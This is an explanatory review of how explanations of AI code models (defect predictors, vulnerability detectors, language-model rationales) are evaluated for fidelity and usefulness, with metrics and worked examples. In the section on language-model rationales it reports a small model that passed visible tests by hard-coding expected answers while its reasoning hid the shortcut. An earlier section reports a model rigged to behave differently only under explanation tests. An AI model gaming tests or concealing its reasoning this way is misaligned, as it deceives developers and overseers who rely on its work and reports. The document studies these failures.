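# Evaluating whether explanations of AI code models help developers: user studies, baselines and task-specific metrics

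## Code models, their explanations and what counts as help

Code models are machine-learning models that take or produce source code or facts about it. Developers use them to find probable bugs, search a codebase, complete and repair code, and check changes before a team merges them. Many of these tools show an explanation with the output. An explanation here is anything that conveys, or should convey, why the model gave that output, such as scores, highlighted lines, a rule or a paragraph of text. Explanations are meant to help developers make better use of the output, for example by fixing a real bug sooner or dismissing a false alarm. Accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to help, so researchers have to measure its effect on developers' work and cannot infer it from the explanation alone.

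### The models

A defect predictor estimates whether a file or a commit (one recorded set of changes) contains a bug. Many file-level predictors use measurements such as the file's size or the number of people who have edited it. Commit-level predictors rank incoming changes so that reviewers can start with the riskiest. A vulnerability detector estimates whether code, often a single function, contains a security flaw. Code search returns code that matches a question in ordinary language, completion continues what the developer is typing, and program repair proposes a patch for a known bug. Review models comment on a proposed change. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, running commands and tests, and editing code over many steps before it returns a result.

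Research on explanations has covered these tools unevenly. *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) covers 108 studies, sorted into 23 tasks. Defect prediction accounts for 19 of the studies and vulnerability detection for 14, compared with two each for code search, program repair and code review. Coding agents are not among the tasks. Part of the reason for this imbalance is that a yes-or-no predictor has one output to explain, whereas a generated patch consists of hundreds of tokens (the words and symbols that a model processes), each with its own causes.

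### The forms explanations take

Six forms cover most of what developers meet in practice.

| Form | What the developer sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | A number for each input, for or against the output | "Number of developers who edited this file: +0.35" |
| Highlighted lines or tokens | The parts of the code that influenced the output most | A detector marks the line that opens a history file without restricting who may read it |
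| Rule | A condition under which the model gives this output | If a bug took more than 13.9 days to fix and its last status was "resolved, fixed", the model predicts that someone will reopen it |
| Counterfactual | A change to the input that would alter the output | "With a length check before the copy, the detector would not flag this function" |
| Text | A reason in sentences | "Any local user can read the file that this function writes" |
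| Trajectory | The recorded sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and results | The agent ran the failing test, searched for a function name, edited two files and ran the test again |

Cao and colleagues found that numeric explanations were the most common (about 27%), followed by text (23%), source code and rules (20% each) and visual displays (9%). The task does not determine the form. Explanations for vulnerability detectors, for example, included descriptions, lists of suspicious statements and rules.

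Two general-purpose explainers, LIME and SHAP, produce many of the scores and highlights. Both measure how the model's output responds to changes in the input, without using the model's internals.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). To explain one prediction, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting tokens from a function, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model, typically a linear one with few terms, to these outputs and uses its coefficients as the scores. LIME draws the copies at random, which adds uncertainty to the scores, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows.

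SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, takes its scores from game theory. It treats the features as players in a game whose payout is the prediction, and gives each feature its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could join the game. For a feature *i* in the full set *F*, with *v(S)* as the expected output when only the features in *S* are known, the score is

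φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The scores add up exactly to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction, which LIME does not guarantee. If a predictor's average defect probability is 0.20 and it gives this file 0.70, the scores must sum to 0.50, for example +0.35 for the number of developers, +0.20 for recent changes and −0.05 for file size.

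The sum runs over every subset of the other features, so the exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as features are added. Just 20 features have more than a million subsets. Tools therefore approximate the sum, but explaining a function with several hundred tokens still takes a lot of computation. The calculation also subtracts one model output from another, which can't be done when the outputs are patches or summaries instead of numbers. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a method named FeatureSHAP. The method scores larger units of the input instead of single tokens, and it measures how similar the model's output stays to the original after it alters a unit.

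### Explaining the model and explaining the code

Developers often ask an assistant to explain a piece of code, and anyone can check the answer by reading or running the code. When a developer asks why a detector flagged that code, reading the code can't settle the question, because the answer depends on the detector. A study can therefore show that generated text helps people understand a program without showing whether knowing a model's reason helps them.

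Many studies of language-model assistants test only whether the assistant helps people understand code. Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen (2025) reviewed 31 papers from 2022 to 2024 in *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants*. All 31 present a tool or teaching method that uses an assistant to improve people's understanding of code. The review reports that the assistants often gave inaccurate or unclear explanations and that novices struggled to write effective prompts. In related work it discusses, assistants reduced the time students needed for more complex tasks but did not improve their understanding of the code. Accuracy was a serious problem in the early work. According to *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026), one of the first evaluations found that 67.2% of the explanations by Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, were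 correct. That figure is out of date because current models are far stronger, but even a perfect score on the same test would not show why a model produced a given output.

A language model can also write a rationale for its own patch or warning. The model generates this text in the same way as any other, and nothing in that procedure ties it to the computation behind the patch or warning, even though it reads like a report of the model's reasoning. Sun (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation may be readable and persuasive without matching the model's decision process. A rationale can influence the model's answer only if the model writes the rationale first, and even then it may leave out what mattered most.

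In some systems, a second model writes the explanation. For example, *Towards Human-interpretable Explanation in Code Clone Detection using LLM-based Post Hoc Explainer* (2025) uses a language model to explain the output of a tool that finds duplicated code. Such an explanation can reflect the first model's reason only as far as the prompt contains evidence about it. An agent's trajectory includes tool calls and their results, which record events, so a developer can trust that the agent ran a certain test. The messages between them are generated text and are as open to doubt as any other rationale.

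Some research falls between explaining the model and explaining the code. About 20% of the studies that Cao and colleagues collected add outside knowledge to the output, such as the predicted type of vulnerability or a description of its root cause. A developer may well need this information to fix the flaw, but it can be correct about the flaw even if the detector flagged the function for an unrelated reason.

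### Fidelity, plausibility and usefulness

An invented example helps distinguish three properties of an explanation that are easy to confuse. Suppose a detector correctly flags a function as flawed because, on line 12, the function copies a user's input into a fixed-size buffer without checking the length. Suppose also that the detector's output depends almost entirely on the word "legacy" in the function's name, because many vulnerable functions in its training data had similar names.

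Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. A highlight on the name has high fidelity here, while one on line 12 has low fidelity because a developer could repair that line and the detector would still flag the function.

Plausibility is how well an explanation matches the right reason, as judged by people or given by reference labels. The two highlights rank in the opposite order on this measure, because a security expert would approve of highlighting line 12 and find highlighting the name absurd.

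Usefulness is the measured improvement in a developer's work when the explanation is shown. A researcher could measure it by giving some developers the bare warning and others the warning with line 12 highlighted, then comparing how many fix the flaw and how long they take. In this case the unfaithful highlight would probably help, because it happens to point at the bug. But if a safe function also has "legacy" in its name, the detector raises a false alarm, and a highlight on a harmless copying operation could persuade a developer to rewrite sound code. The faithful highlight would help more there, because a developer who learns that the name triggered the alarm can dismiss it. Usefulness therefore depends partly on how often the model is right in the study's cases. It also differs from perceived usefulness, the developer's own rating, which a persuasive false reason may well raise.

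Terminology varies between authors. Sun treats faithfulness, plausibility and utility as complementary. Cao and colleagues use "correctness" to mean fidelity and "coherence" to mean agreement with prior knowledge.

### Three levels of evaluation

The standard scheme for testing explanations comes from outside software engineering. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) objected that researchers tended to judge interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in whether people take part and how close the task is to real work.

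*Functionally-grounded evaluation* involves no people and uses a formal score as a proxy for explanation quality, such as the number of conditions in a rule, or the share of highlighted lines that a reference list also marks as faulty. It costs little and is easy to repeat. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that kind of explanation, but they also allow it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

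*Human-grounded evaluation* gives people a simplified task. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, or they may use an explanation and an input to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. They may also have to say what change to the input would alter the output. For a vulnerability detector, a researcher could show students short functions with highlights and ask which functions the detector will flag. Success would show that the students had learned something about the detector, but not that they could repair a flaw.

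*Application-grounded evaluation* has people do the real task and measures how well they perform, for instance whether developers find more of the errors. The original scheme also includes studies in which experts do a shortened version of the task. This matters for software studies because few professionals can spare more than an hour or two. The method requires the most resources and gives the most direct evidence of usefulness.

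The levels should inform each other. Work on real tasks should determine which features a simplified task has to keep, and a formal score should track performance in real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed these links as open problems, including which scores are good proxies for which applications. A researcher who reports only a formal score for a new explainer assumes that the score tracks performance in real use, and a reader should ask whether anyone has tested that assumption.

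### How studies have evaluated explanations so far

The earliest systematic review of the field, *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (Haji Mohammadkhani, Bommi and colleagues, 2023), found little common practice. It identified 24 studies from a search that ran to June 2022, 11 of them on defect prediction. Many of the 24 did not evaluate their explanations and offered only a visual display. The reviewers concluded that explanations had been helpful for some tasks, but this is weak evidence about developers. They relied on the original papers' judgements of helpfulness, and much of the reported help was better models or more precise predictions, such as a faulty line instead of a faulty file.

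The review by Cao and colleagues covers 2012 to 2024 and is more detailed. About 60% of its 108 studies did not compare their method with any baseline. The others often used a transparent model or a conventional expert system, which is a different comparison from showing developers the prediction without its explanation. Studies of the same task seldom chose the same baselines. Eight of the 14 papers on vulnerability detection used at least two baselines, but only two papers had any in common, and their overlap was slight. About 33% of the studies used an existing benchmark, and a further 28.7% built their own.

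The journal version, *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for ML/DL-based Software Engineering*, which appeared in October 2025, gives the full breakdown of evaluation methods. Thirty-four studies (about 32%) relied only on anecdotes or a user study, 26 used only quantitative metrics and 17 combined the two. The reviewers marked the other 31 as "not applicable". Across the 43 studies with quantitative metrics, they counted more than 30 different metrics. Because the reviewers put worked examples and experiments with people into one category, it is unclear from their figures how many studies included human participants. The number is at most 51 on this classification, and probably well below that.

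The reviewed studies measure plausibility more often than fidelity. In the review's list of the main metrics, 20 studies appear under agreement with prior knowledge or reference labels and eight under fidelity. Eight is an overcount, because one of the fidelity metrics, rank-biased overlap, measures how closely two explainers agree, which they can do while both being wrong about the model.

A newer review suggests that language models have made the problem worse. In *From Black-Box to Glass-Box*, Le and Le searched three databases on 15 January 2026 and selected 59 studies. They judged that 16 had partially validated the faithfulness of their explanations, 43 had not validated it at all, and none had validated it fully. Only four of the 37 studies of language models reached partial validation, compared with 12 of the 22 others. Le and Le also describe the evaluations with people as small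 and note that long-term studies are absent. These counts need some caution because the selection is loose. It includes other surveys, which had no explanations of their own to validate, and work on financial advice, nuclear control and computer vision. The contrast between language models and older methods is still large enough to take seriously.

User studies are rare in machine-learning research on explanations in general. *Position* (2026), which calls for firmer foundations in explainability research, used a language model to survey the literature. It found that 56% of papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, while 11% included a user study. The survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

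## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

Nobody has a reference list of a neural network's true reasons, so researchers test fidelity indirectly. They usually change the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important, then check whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies. Researchers need access to the model to run these tests, but they don't need developers as participants.

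### Deleting or keeping the highlighted code

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two scores for text classifiers that carry over directly to code. Let *m(x)* be the probability that the model gives its predicted class on input *x*, and let *r* be the highlighted tokens. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence when the highlighted tokens are deleted. It should have low sufficiency, because the model stays almost as confident when given only those tokens. Negative comprehensiveness means that deleting the tokens made the model more confident, which is odd if its prediction relied on them.

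Suppose the invented detector from the previous section, which reacts to the word "legacy", gives this C function a 0.90 probability of being vulnerable:

```c
void legacy_copy(char *input) {
    char buf[16];
    strcpy(buf, input);
    puts(buf);
}
```

The real flaw is the `strcpy` call, which copies the input into a 16-byte buffer without checking its length. A researcher tests two explanations, one highlighting the function's name and the other the `strcpy` call, and compares them with a random highlight.

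| Highlight | Output without it | Output with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `legacy_copy` | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| `strcpy(buf, input);` | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Seven random tokens (average of many draws) | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The name passes both tests. The faulty statement does slightly worse than random tokens, even though a security expert would choose it. The statement also had an advantage because it contains seven tokens and the name only one, and deleting more code tends to lower the output more.

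To reduce this effect of length, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the drops. On film reviews, LIME's average comprehensiveness was 0.187, compared with 0.129 for the model's attention weights (internal numbers that control how tokens influence each other) and 0.058 for random scores. The attention weights were less faithful than LIME but more plausible, since they agreed better with the passages that people had marked.

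Some vulnerability detectors read code as a graph, with statements as nodes and data and control flow as edges. *Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested ten explainers on seven such detectors, with random node selection as a reference, and used two scores. Fidelity+ is the drop in the detector's output after masking the nodes the explainer marks as important, which corresponds to comprehensiveness. Fidelity− is one minus the drop when only those nodes remain, so higher is better for both. On real-world code, random nodes also had high fidelity−, so the researchers relied mainly on fidelity+. The same explainer's fidelity also varied widely between detectors and datasets. A score of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without the random score for the same detector and dataset.

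Deletion can also miss real reasons for a model's output. If a function contains two unsafe copies and either one is enough to trigger the detector, deleting one hardly changes the output. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) describes the same limitation for tests that insert one word at a time. Deleting groups of tokens partly addresses this, but the number of possible groups grows quickly.

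A model developer could also inflate these scores deliberately. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) combined a model with a detector that recognises altered inputs, so that the model's behaviour changed only during the test. On a set of yes-or-no questions, LIME's combined score rose from 0.16 to 1.00 while the model's accuracy on normal inputs stayed the same.

### Why deletion is unreliable on code

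Deleting the name from the example leaves `void (char *input)`, which is not valid C. The drop from 0.90 to 0.25 might come from the missing name or from the broken syntax, because a detector that has only seen complete functions can behave unpredictably on such input. *Robin* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) raises this objection for code classifiers in general. Broken programs are common in such tests. *Extracting Label-specific Key Input Features for Neural Code Intelligence Models* (2022) reports that when a standard reduction method repeatedly removed tokens from programs, only about 10% of the candidates were valid.

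The problem also affects language models that write code one token at a time. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, argue that removing tokens gives these models inputs unlike their training data, so they test explainers with fluent rewritten inputs instead. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires faithful scores to predict what happens when someone makes a valid change to the input. It counts masking as valid only if the model was trained on masked inputs.

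One remedy is to replace tokens instead of deleting them. In the example, a researcher could rename the function to `copy_text`. If the output falls to 0.28, the name mattered. If it stays at 0.86, the earlier drop came mostly from the broken syntax.

Cito, Murali and colleagues (2021) automated such replacements at Facebook in *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*. Their method hides one or more tokens and uses a masked language model, which predicts missing tokens from the surrounding code, to propose plausible substitutes. It keeps the substitutes that change the classifier's prediction. Their example of a replacement to avoid is changing a function's return value to the meaningless `await 5`, which may change a prediction about slow code without affecting the cause of the slowness.

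Cito and colleagues compared replacement with deletion on 11 code changes. Deletion found no explanation for four of them. Replacement won or tied on ten changes, and deletion won or tied on two. The judges chose the winner first by agreement with an expert's reason and then by brevity, so the result favours replacement on plausibility but does not show which method is more faithful to the model. Replacement is slow, taking about 30 seconds for a small change and up to ten minutes for a very large one. A substitute can also introduce a new cause of the model's prediction, so a careful test averages over several substitutes.

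Another remedy is to remove whole pieces of a program, following the grammar of the language. *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (2022) uses this approach to find a small program that keeps the model's prediction, and every candidate it tries is syntactically valid. The approach is also faster, taking eight minutes on large programs in the related study of key input features, compared with about 17 for token deletion. However, a syntactically valid program can still be abnormal. Removing the line `char buf[16];` from the example leaves a function that parses but uses an undeclared variable.

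Researchers can also adapt the model to incomplete code. Li and colleagues trained two additional classifiers, called approximators, one on the important features and the other on the rest, so that inputs with missing parts would be familiar to them. Their explainer had 67.22% higher fidelity than three existing explainers when measured on an approximator, but only 6.11% higher on the original classifier. The smaller figure is more relevant to developers because they see the original classifier's warnings, but unfamiliar inputs are also more likely to distort it.

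A different kind of test plants a feature whose correct score is known. Vitale and colleagues inserted irrelevant text into prompts for code models and kept only cases where the output stayed the same. Their FeatureSHAP method gave this text very low scores, and did better than random scores or scores from a language model. The test somewhat favours FeatureSHAP, which also measures changes in output. In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted a feature that correlated with the model's output but did not affect it. LIME and SHAP both tended to credit this feature, so they can make a feature that is only correlated with a prediction look like its cause.

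### Surrogate fit and stability

LIME allows a further check. The simple model it fits, called the surrogate, should reproduce the original model's outputs on the altered copies of the input. The usual measure of fit is R squared:

R² = 1 − Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² / Σ π(z) [f(z) − f̄]²

Here *z* runs over the altered copies, *f* is the original model, *g* is the surrogate, π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the original input, and f̄ is the weighted average of the model's outputs. An R² of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the outputs exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting their average. At 0.30, the surrogate misses 70% of the variation in the outputs, so its coefficients are a poor summary of the model.

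A linear surrogate is likely to fit poorly when features matter only in combination. Suppose a detector flags only functions that read outside input and lack a length check. The surrogate has to split this joint effect into two scores, so it cannot show that removing either condition would clear the warning.

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) recommends checking the surrogate's fit because LIME explains the surrogate directly and the original model only indirectly. A high R² means only that the surrogate closely matches the model on the altered copies that LIME drew. If most of those copies are broken programs, a high R² may mostly reflect how well the surrogate describes the model's behaviour on broken programs.

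Because of LIME's random sampling, two runs on the same prediction can give different scores. A simple stability test runs the explainer perhaps 20 times and compares the *k* highest-scoring features in every pair of runs:

stability = average over pairs of |A ∩ B| / k

If two runs share three of their top five features, that pair scores 0.6. Low stability is a clear warning because the model has not changed between runs, so at least one of them must be misleading about which features matter most. An explainer can repeat the same mistake every time, so high stability is much weaker evidence that its explanations are faithful.

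Some studies change more than the random seed, and their results are harder to interpret. *Explainable Software Defect Prediction* (Shin, Aleithan and colleagues, 2021) tested LIME and BreakDown, an explainer that adds features one at a time and records how the prediction changes. The study used 32 releases of nine Java projects and varied the training data, the method of balancing it and the type of classifier. The explanations differed significantly between these settings. For one file, two models both predicted a defect, but LIME's top ten features for the two models shared only two features.

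Shin and colleagues show that a developer could receive a different explanation after a routine retraining, which is a practical problem. They conclude that both explainers are unreliable, but their experiment cannot distinguish an unstable explainer from a changed model. Two models can reach the same answer for different reasons, and faithful explanations of them should then differ.

Li and colleagues kept the model fixed and renamed the variables in a program that compares two strings. The predicted class stayed the same, but only one of the top five features in the explanation remained. This suggests more strongly that the explainer caused the change, though a classifier that relies on variable names could also have used different features to reach the same prediction.

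### When explainers disagree

Developers who run several explainers on one prediction often get conflicting explanations. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) defines measures of this conflict, based on interviews with data scientists. Three of them compare the top *k* features of two explanations. Feature agreement is the share of features that appear in both lists. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts only those that push the prediction in the same direction in both explanations.

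Roy, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *XMENTOR*, applied these measures to defect prediction and built a plugin for the code editor VS Code that merges LIME, SHAP and BreakDown. They illustrate the problem with a made-up example of seven features, F1 to F7. The top three are:

| Explainer | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | F1 (+) | F2 (−) | F3 (+) |
| SHAP | F1 (+) | F3 (−) | F2 (+) |
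| BreakDown | F1 (+) | F3 (+) | F2 (−) |

The LIME and SHAP explanations contain the same three features, so their feature agreement is 3/3. Only F1 has the same rank in both lists, and only F1 has the same sign, so rank and sign agreement are each 1/3. A developer would conclude from LIME that F3 raises the risk of a defect, and from SHAP that F3 lowers it.

Rank-biased overlap is another measure for ranked lists, and gives more weight to the top positions. With *A_d* and *B_d* as the first *d* items of each list, it is

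RBO = (1 − p) Σ from d = 1 to ∞ of p^(d−1) × |A_d ∩ B_d| / d

The constant *p*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. For short lists, a simple version stops at the last item and divides by the sum of the weights. The overlap between LIME and SHAP is 1, 1/2 and 1 at the first three depths, so with p = 0.9 the result is (1 + 0.45 + 0.81) / 2.71, or about 0.83. This high score does not reflect the opposite signs of F2 and F3, which a developer would probably notice first.

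On data from nine Java projects, Roy and colleagues found that LIME and BreakDown disagreed most, while SHAP and BreakDown agreed most. Disagreements about the rank of features were far more common than disagreements about the sign of their contributions. Roy and colleagues suggest that SHAP and BreakDown agree because both, unlike LIME, divide the prediction into parts that add up to the whole. If so, the agreement comes from a shared method of calculation and is not independent evidence that either explainer is right.

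XMENTOR first sets the number of features to show at three, five or ten, depending on how many the model uses. It then selects features whose rank and sign the explainers agree on, accepting majority agreement when strict agreement leaves too few. In the example, the merged list is F1, F3, F2, F5 and F6, even though two of the three explainers gave F6 no influence. Roy and colleagues did not test whether merged lists are more faithful to the model than the lists they replace.

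They surveyed 42 software practitioners, all of whom already knew explanation methods. Thirty-seven installed and used the plugin, and the other five answered only the questions about disagreement. Of those 37, about 86% chose the merged view as their default, about 92% agreed that it increased their trust, and 33 would definitely recommend the tool. A few still wanted the separate explanations for difficult cases.

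The study measured preference, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that it did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. Participants had also read how merging resolves disagreement before rating it, which may have encouraged favourable answers. A single list is easier to read than three conflicting ones, even if it is wrong. Hiding the conflict could do harm, because disagreement may be the only sign a developer gets that an explanation is uncertain.

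Roy and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-5 rate the explanations from 1 to 5. The merged view narrowly came first for completeness and relevance, but SHAP was ahead on clarity, 3.81 to 3.75. These ratings concern how the explanations read, so they are not evidence of fidelity either.

### Rationales written by language models

The same principle applies to a written rationale, although it has no scores to rank. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, is faithful only if the answer depends causally on the stated steps and the text includes every factor critical to the answer. The text doesn't have to describe every internal computation.

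Much recent work on vulnerability detection tests whether the rationale is correct about the code, not whether it is faithful to the model. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, gave ten language models the vulnerable and repaired code for 114 known vulnerabilities. They used GPT-5 to compare each stated cause with an expert-verified diagnosis. The stated reasoning was wrong for 30.3% of the correct verdicts. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function, but its explanation attributed the flaw to a `sprintf` call and described the faulty `strncpy` call as good practice, so a developer who followed it would leave the real bug in place.

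The 30.3% figure is a poor guide to current systems because it covers models as old as GPT-3.5 and as small as Llama 3.2 3B, and none newer than 2025. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found much better results with GPT-5.4. One reviewer rated 97.6% of its 210 explanations of code as fully correct, and the other rated 99.5% as fully correct. However, the two studies used different tasks, and the second sampled only 30 functions.

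Neither result shows whether the rationales were faithful. In the `sprintf` case, the model may have flagged the function because of that call. If so, its rationale was faithful even though it was wrong about the code. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes a model whose reasoning relied on an outdated comment instead of the code. The paper's auditing tool, VERA, makes models write their reasoning in a structured form that a program can check against the source. VERA would rightly reject a rationale based on that comment, even though the comment may have misled the model.

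A researcher can test fidelity by changing the cause that the rationale names. In the `sprintf` example, the researcher would replace the call with a version that limits the length and ask the model again. If the model now labels the function safe, the call mattered to the verdict. If the warning remains, the call was not necessary for the verdict, but it could still have been one of two sufficient reasons. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) adds that the researcher must present the changed input in a new conversation, since the model's earlier answer could otherwise influence the new one. The researcher should also run both versions several times because the model's answers can vary.

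*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives the clearest example of an unfaithful rationale for code. In its experiments, Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, was trained with rewards for solutions that passed visible tests. The model often passed by writing a lookup table of the expected answers, and these solutions then failed hidden tests. After ordinary training, its reasoning often contained only generic remarks about debugging and did not mention the table, so a developer who read only that reasoning would have had no warning of the shortcut. Three modified training methods made the model reveal the table more often but did not necessarily stop it from cheating. Larger models may behave differently, but the experiment shows that a model can pass the visible tests and give sensible reasoning that omits the decisive step.

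Larger models seem to explain themselves more faithfully in at least one respect. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change, and larger models succeeded more often. When the prompt first asked for a rationale, the edits became smaller and closer to human reasons but less faithful. Asking an assistant for a better explanation may therefore produce one that is more convincing but not more faithful.

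Evaluators still need to read a model's explanations even when they measure its internal state. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) trained models to connect their explanations of code with structured claims that a program can verify. In the best variants, a classifier could recover the claims from the model's internal state during the explanation with 98.6% accuracy, but the generated text was unusable when reviewed manually.

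### What a high fidelity score supports

A high score on a sound deletion or replacement test is evidence that changing the highlighted code, in the way the researcher changed it, affects this model's output more than changing other code does. That evidence is enough to choose between explainers for the same model, and it can also reveal a bad model, such as a detector that reacts to "legacy" in a function's name. The result may not hold for other models, datasets or kinds of change, so a report of fidelity should state the model, dataset and kind of change tested, along with the random reference and the share of altered programs that were valid.

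An explanation can score high on fidelity even when the model's reason is a bad one. When Cheng and colleagues applied GNNExplainer, an explainer for graph models, to the detector IVDetect on a standard set of test programs, fidelity was between 74% and 92%, but the highlighted code covered only 7% to 64% of the lines that trigger the vulnerability. Both the explainer and the detectors may contribute to this low coverage. After the researchers repaired vulnerable functions by hand, the detectors still flagged many of them, which suggests that the detectors had learned features unrelated to the flaws. A faithful explanation of such a detector has to highlight code unrelated to the bug, and only a study with developers can show whether seeing it helps them.

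## Scoring explanations on a developer's task without developers

Many researchers score explanations on a development task, usually finding defective lines, instead of testing the explanations' fidelity. They turn each explanation into an order for reading the code, then calculate how many lines a developer would read in that order before reaching the defects. No developer takes part, so the scores depend on assumptions about how developers work.

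### Turning an explanation into a reading order

*Predicting Defective Lines Using a Model-Agnostic Technique* (Wattanakriengkrai, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2020) uses LIME to reduce how much code developers must read to find a defect. Its tool, Line-DP, trains a defect predictor on the tokens in each file. LIME then finds the tokens that push a file's prediction most strongly towards "defective", and the tool ranks the file's lines by how many of the top 20 tokens they contain. In the nine Java projects studied, the median share of defective lines in a defective file was 1.2% to 2.5%, so a developer who knows only which file is defective may read a lot of sound code.

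Four metrics are common for such rankings. Suppose a 100-line file has five defective lines. Explainer A ranks them 3rd, 7th, 18th, 40th and 90th, while explainer B ranks them 1st, 30th, 45th, 60th and 80th. The last column shows the average result of reading the lines in random order.

| Metric | What it measures | A | B | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-10 accuracy | Whether the first ten lines include a defective one | Yes | Yes | Yes in 42% of cases |
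| Initial false alarms | Clean lines read before the first defective one | 2 | 0 | 15.8 |
| Recall in the top 20% | Share of the defective lines among the first 20 lines | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Effort to reach 20% recall | Share of the file read to find one of the five | 3% | 1% | 16.8% |

Explainer B does better than A on initial false alarms and effort, but its recall is lower than A's and no better than chance. Top-10 accuracy does not distinguish the two. Which explainer is better depends on who will use it.

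Initial false alarms matter most to a developer who is still deciding whether the tool is worth using. Wattanakriengkrai and colleagues chose this metric because developers may stop if they find nothing in the first few lines. Top-k accuracy suits someone who sees a short list beside the code, perhaps during a review, and won't scroll past it. Recall in the top 20% suits a security auditor who has a fixed amount of reading time and for whom every missed flaw is a serious problem. Effort to reach 20% recall suits a team that wants to find some flaws early in a large codebase with the least effort.

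In a small file, the effort metric adds little to the count of initial false alarms. With five defective lines, 20% recall means finding one, so the effort is the number of initial false alarms plus one. Files with so few defects are common. In the Java study, 21% to 46% of defective files had only one defective line, depending on the project.

The 20% budget is too large when a researcher ranks a whole release at once. The smallest dataset in the Java study contains about 260,000 lines, and nobody will read 52,000 of them. Measuring recall in the top 1%, or 2,600 lines, would be closer to what a team could read.

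### Comparing published scores

Papers sometimes use the same name for different calculations. *JITLine* (2021), which ranks the lines within a commit, calculates top-10 accuracy from the number of defective lines in the top ten. Papers on vulnerability detectors often count the functions with at least one vulnerable line in the top ten, which is an easier standard to meet. Papers usually report initial false alarms as a count, but *Predicting Line-Level Defects by Capturing Code Contexts with Hierarchical Transformers* (2023) divides that count by the total number of lines. Explainer A would score 2 under the first definition of initial false alarms and 0.02 under the second.

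The share of defective lines also varies between datasets, and some scores are hard to interpret without it. About half the lines in JITLine's commits are defective, so even a perfect ranking would reach only about 40% recall in the top 20% of lines. JITLine's recall is 20% to 21%, roughly what a random order would give.

Line-DP did somewhat better, with a median recall of 27% in the top 20%. It had a median of 16 initial false alarms, so a developer who gives up after ten clean lines would often find nothing. When Wattanakriengkrai and colleagues trained and tested within the same release, this median was 23% lower than with random guessing, but the difference was not statistically significant. When they trained on one release and tested on the next, which is closer to real use, the reduction was 51% and significant.

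Two tools can also tie on some metrics and differ on others, so reporting only some of them can mislead. *IRJIT* (2022), which predicts risky commits by retrieving similar past changes, compared its line rankings with JITLine's on ten datasets. The two did not differ significantly in top-10 accuracy (medians of 0.64 and 0.61) or initial false alarms, but they did in recall and effort.

Newer tools often skip the explanation and learn to predict defective lines directly. Bugsplorer, introduced in the 2023 paper on hierarchical transformers, ranks lines so that the top 1% to 3% contain 20% of the defective ones. *An Empirical Study on Line Level Software Defect Prediction* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight recent models on 32 datasets. Bugsplorer generally did best except on initial false alarms. The order of the models changed when the researchers tested them on a different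 project instead of a later version of the same one.

If the only goal is to find the line, researchers should compare an explainer with these direct predictors, which are trained for that purpose. An explainer that does worse needs some other justification, such as telling the developer why the file looked risky.

### Agreement with annotated lines

Some explanations highlight a set of lines without ranking them. A researcher can then compare the highlighted set *E* with a reference set *R*:

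precision = |E ∩ R| / |E|

recall = |E ∩ R| / |R|

If explainer A highlighted its top 20 lines, three of which are defective, its recall would be 60% and its precision 15%. With precision this low, the developer would have to dismiss many highlights.

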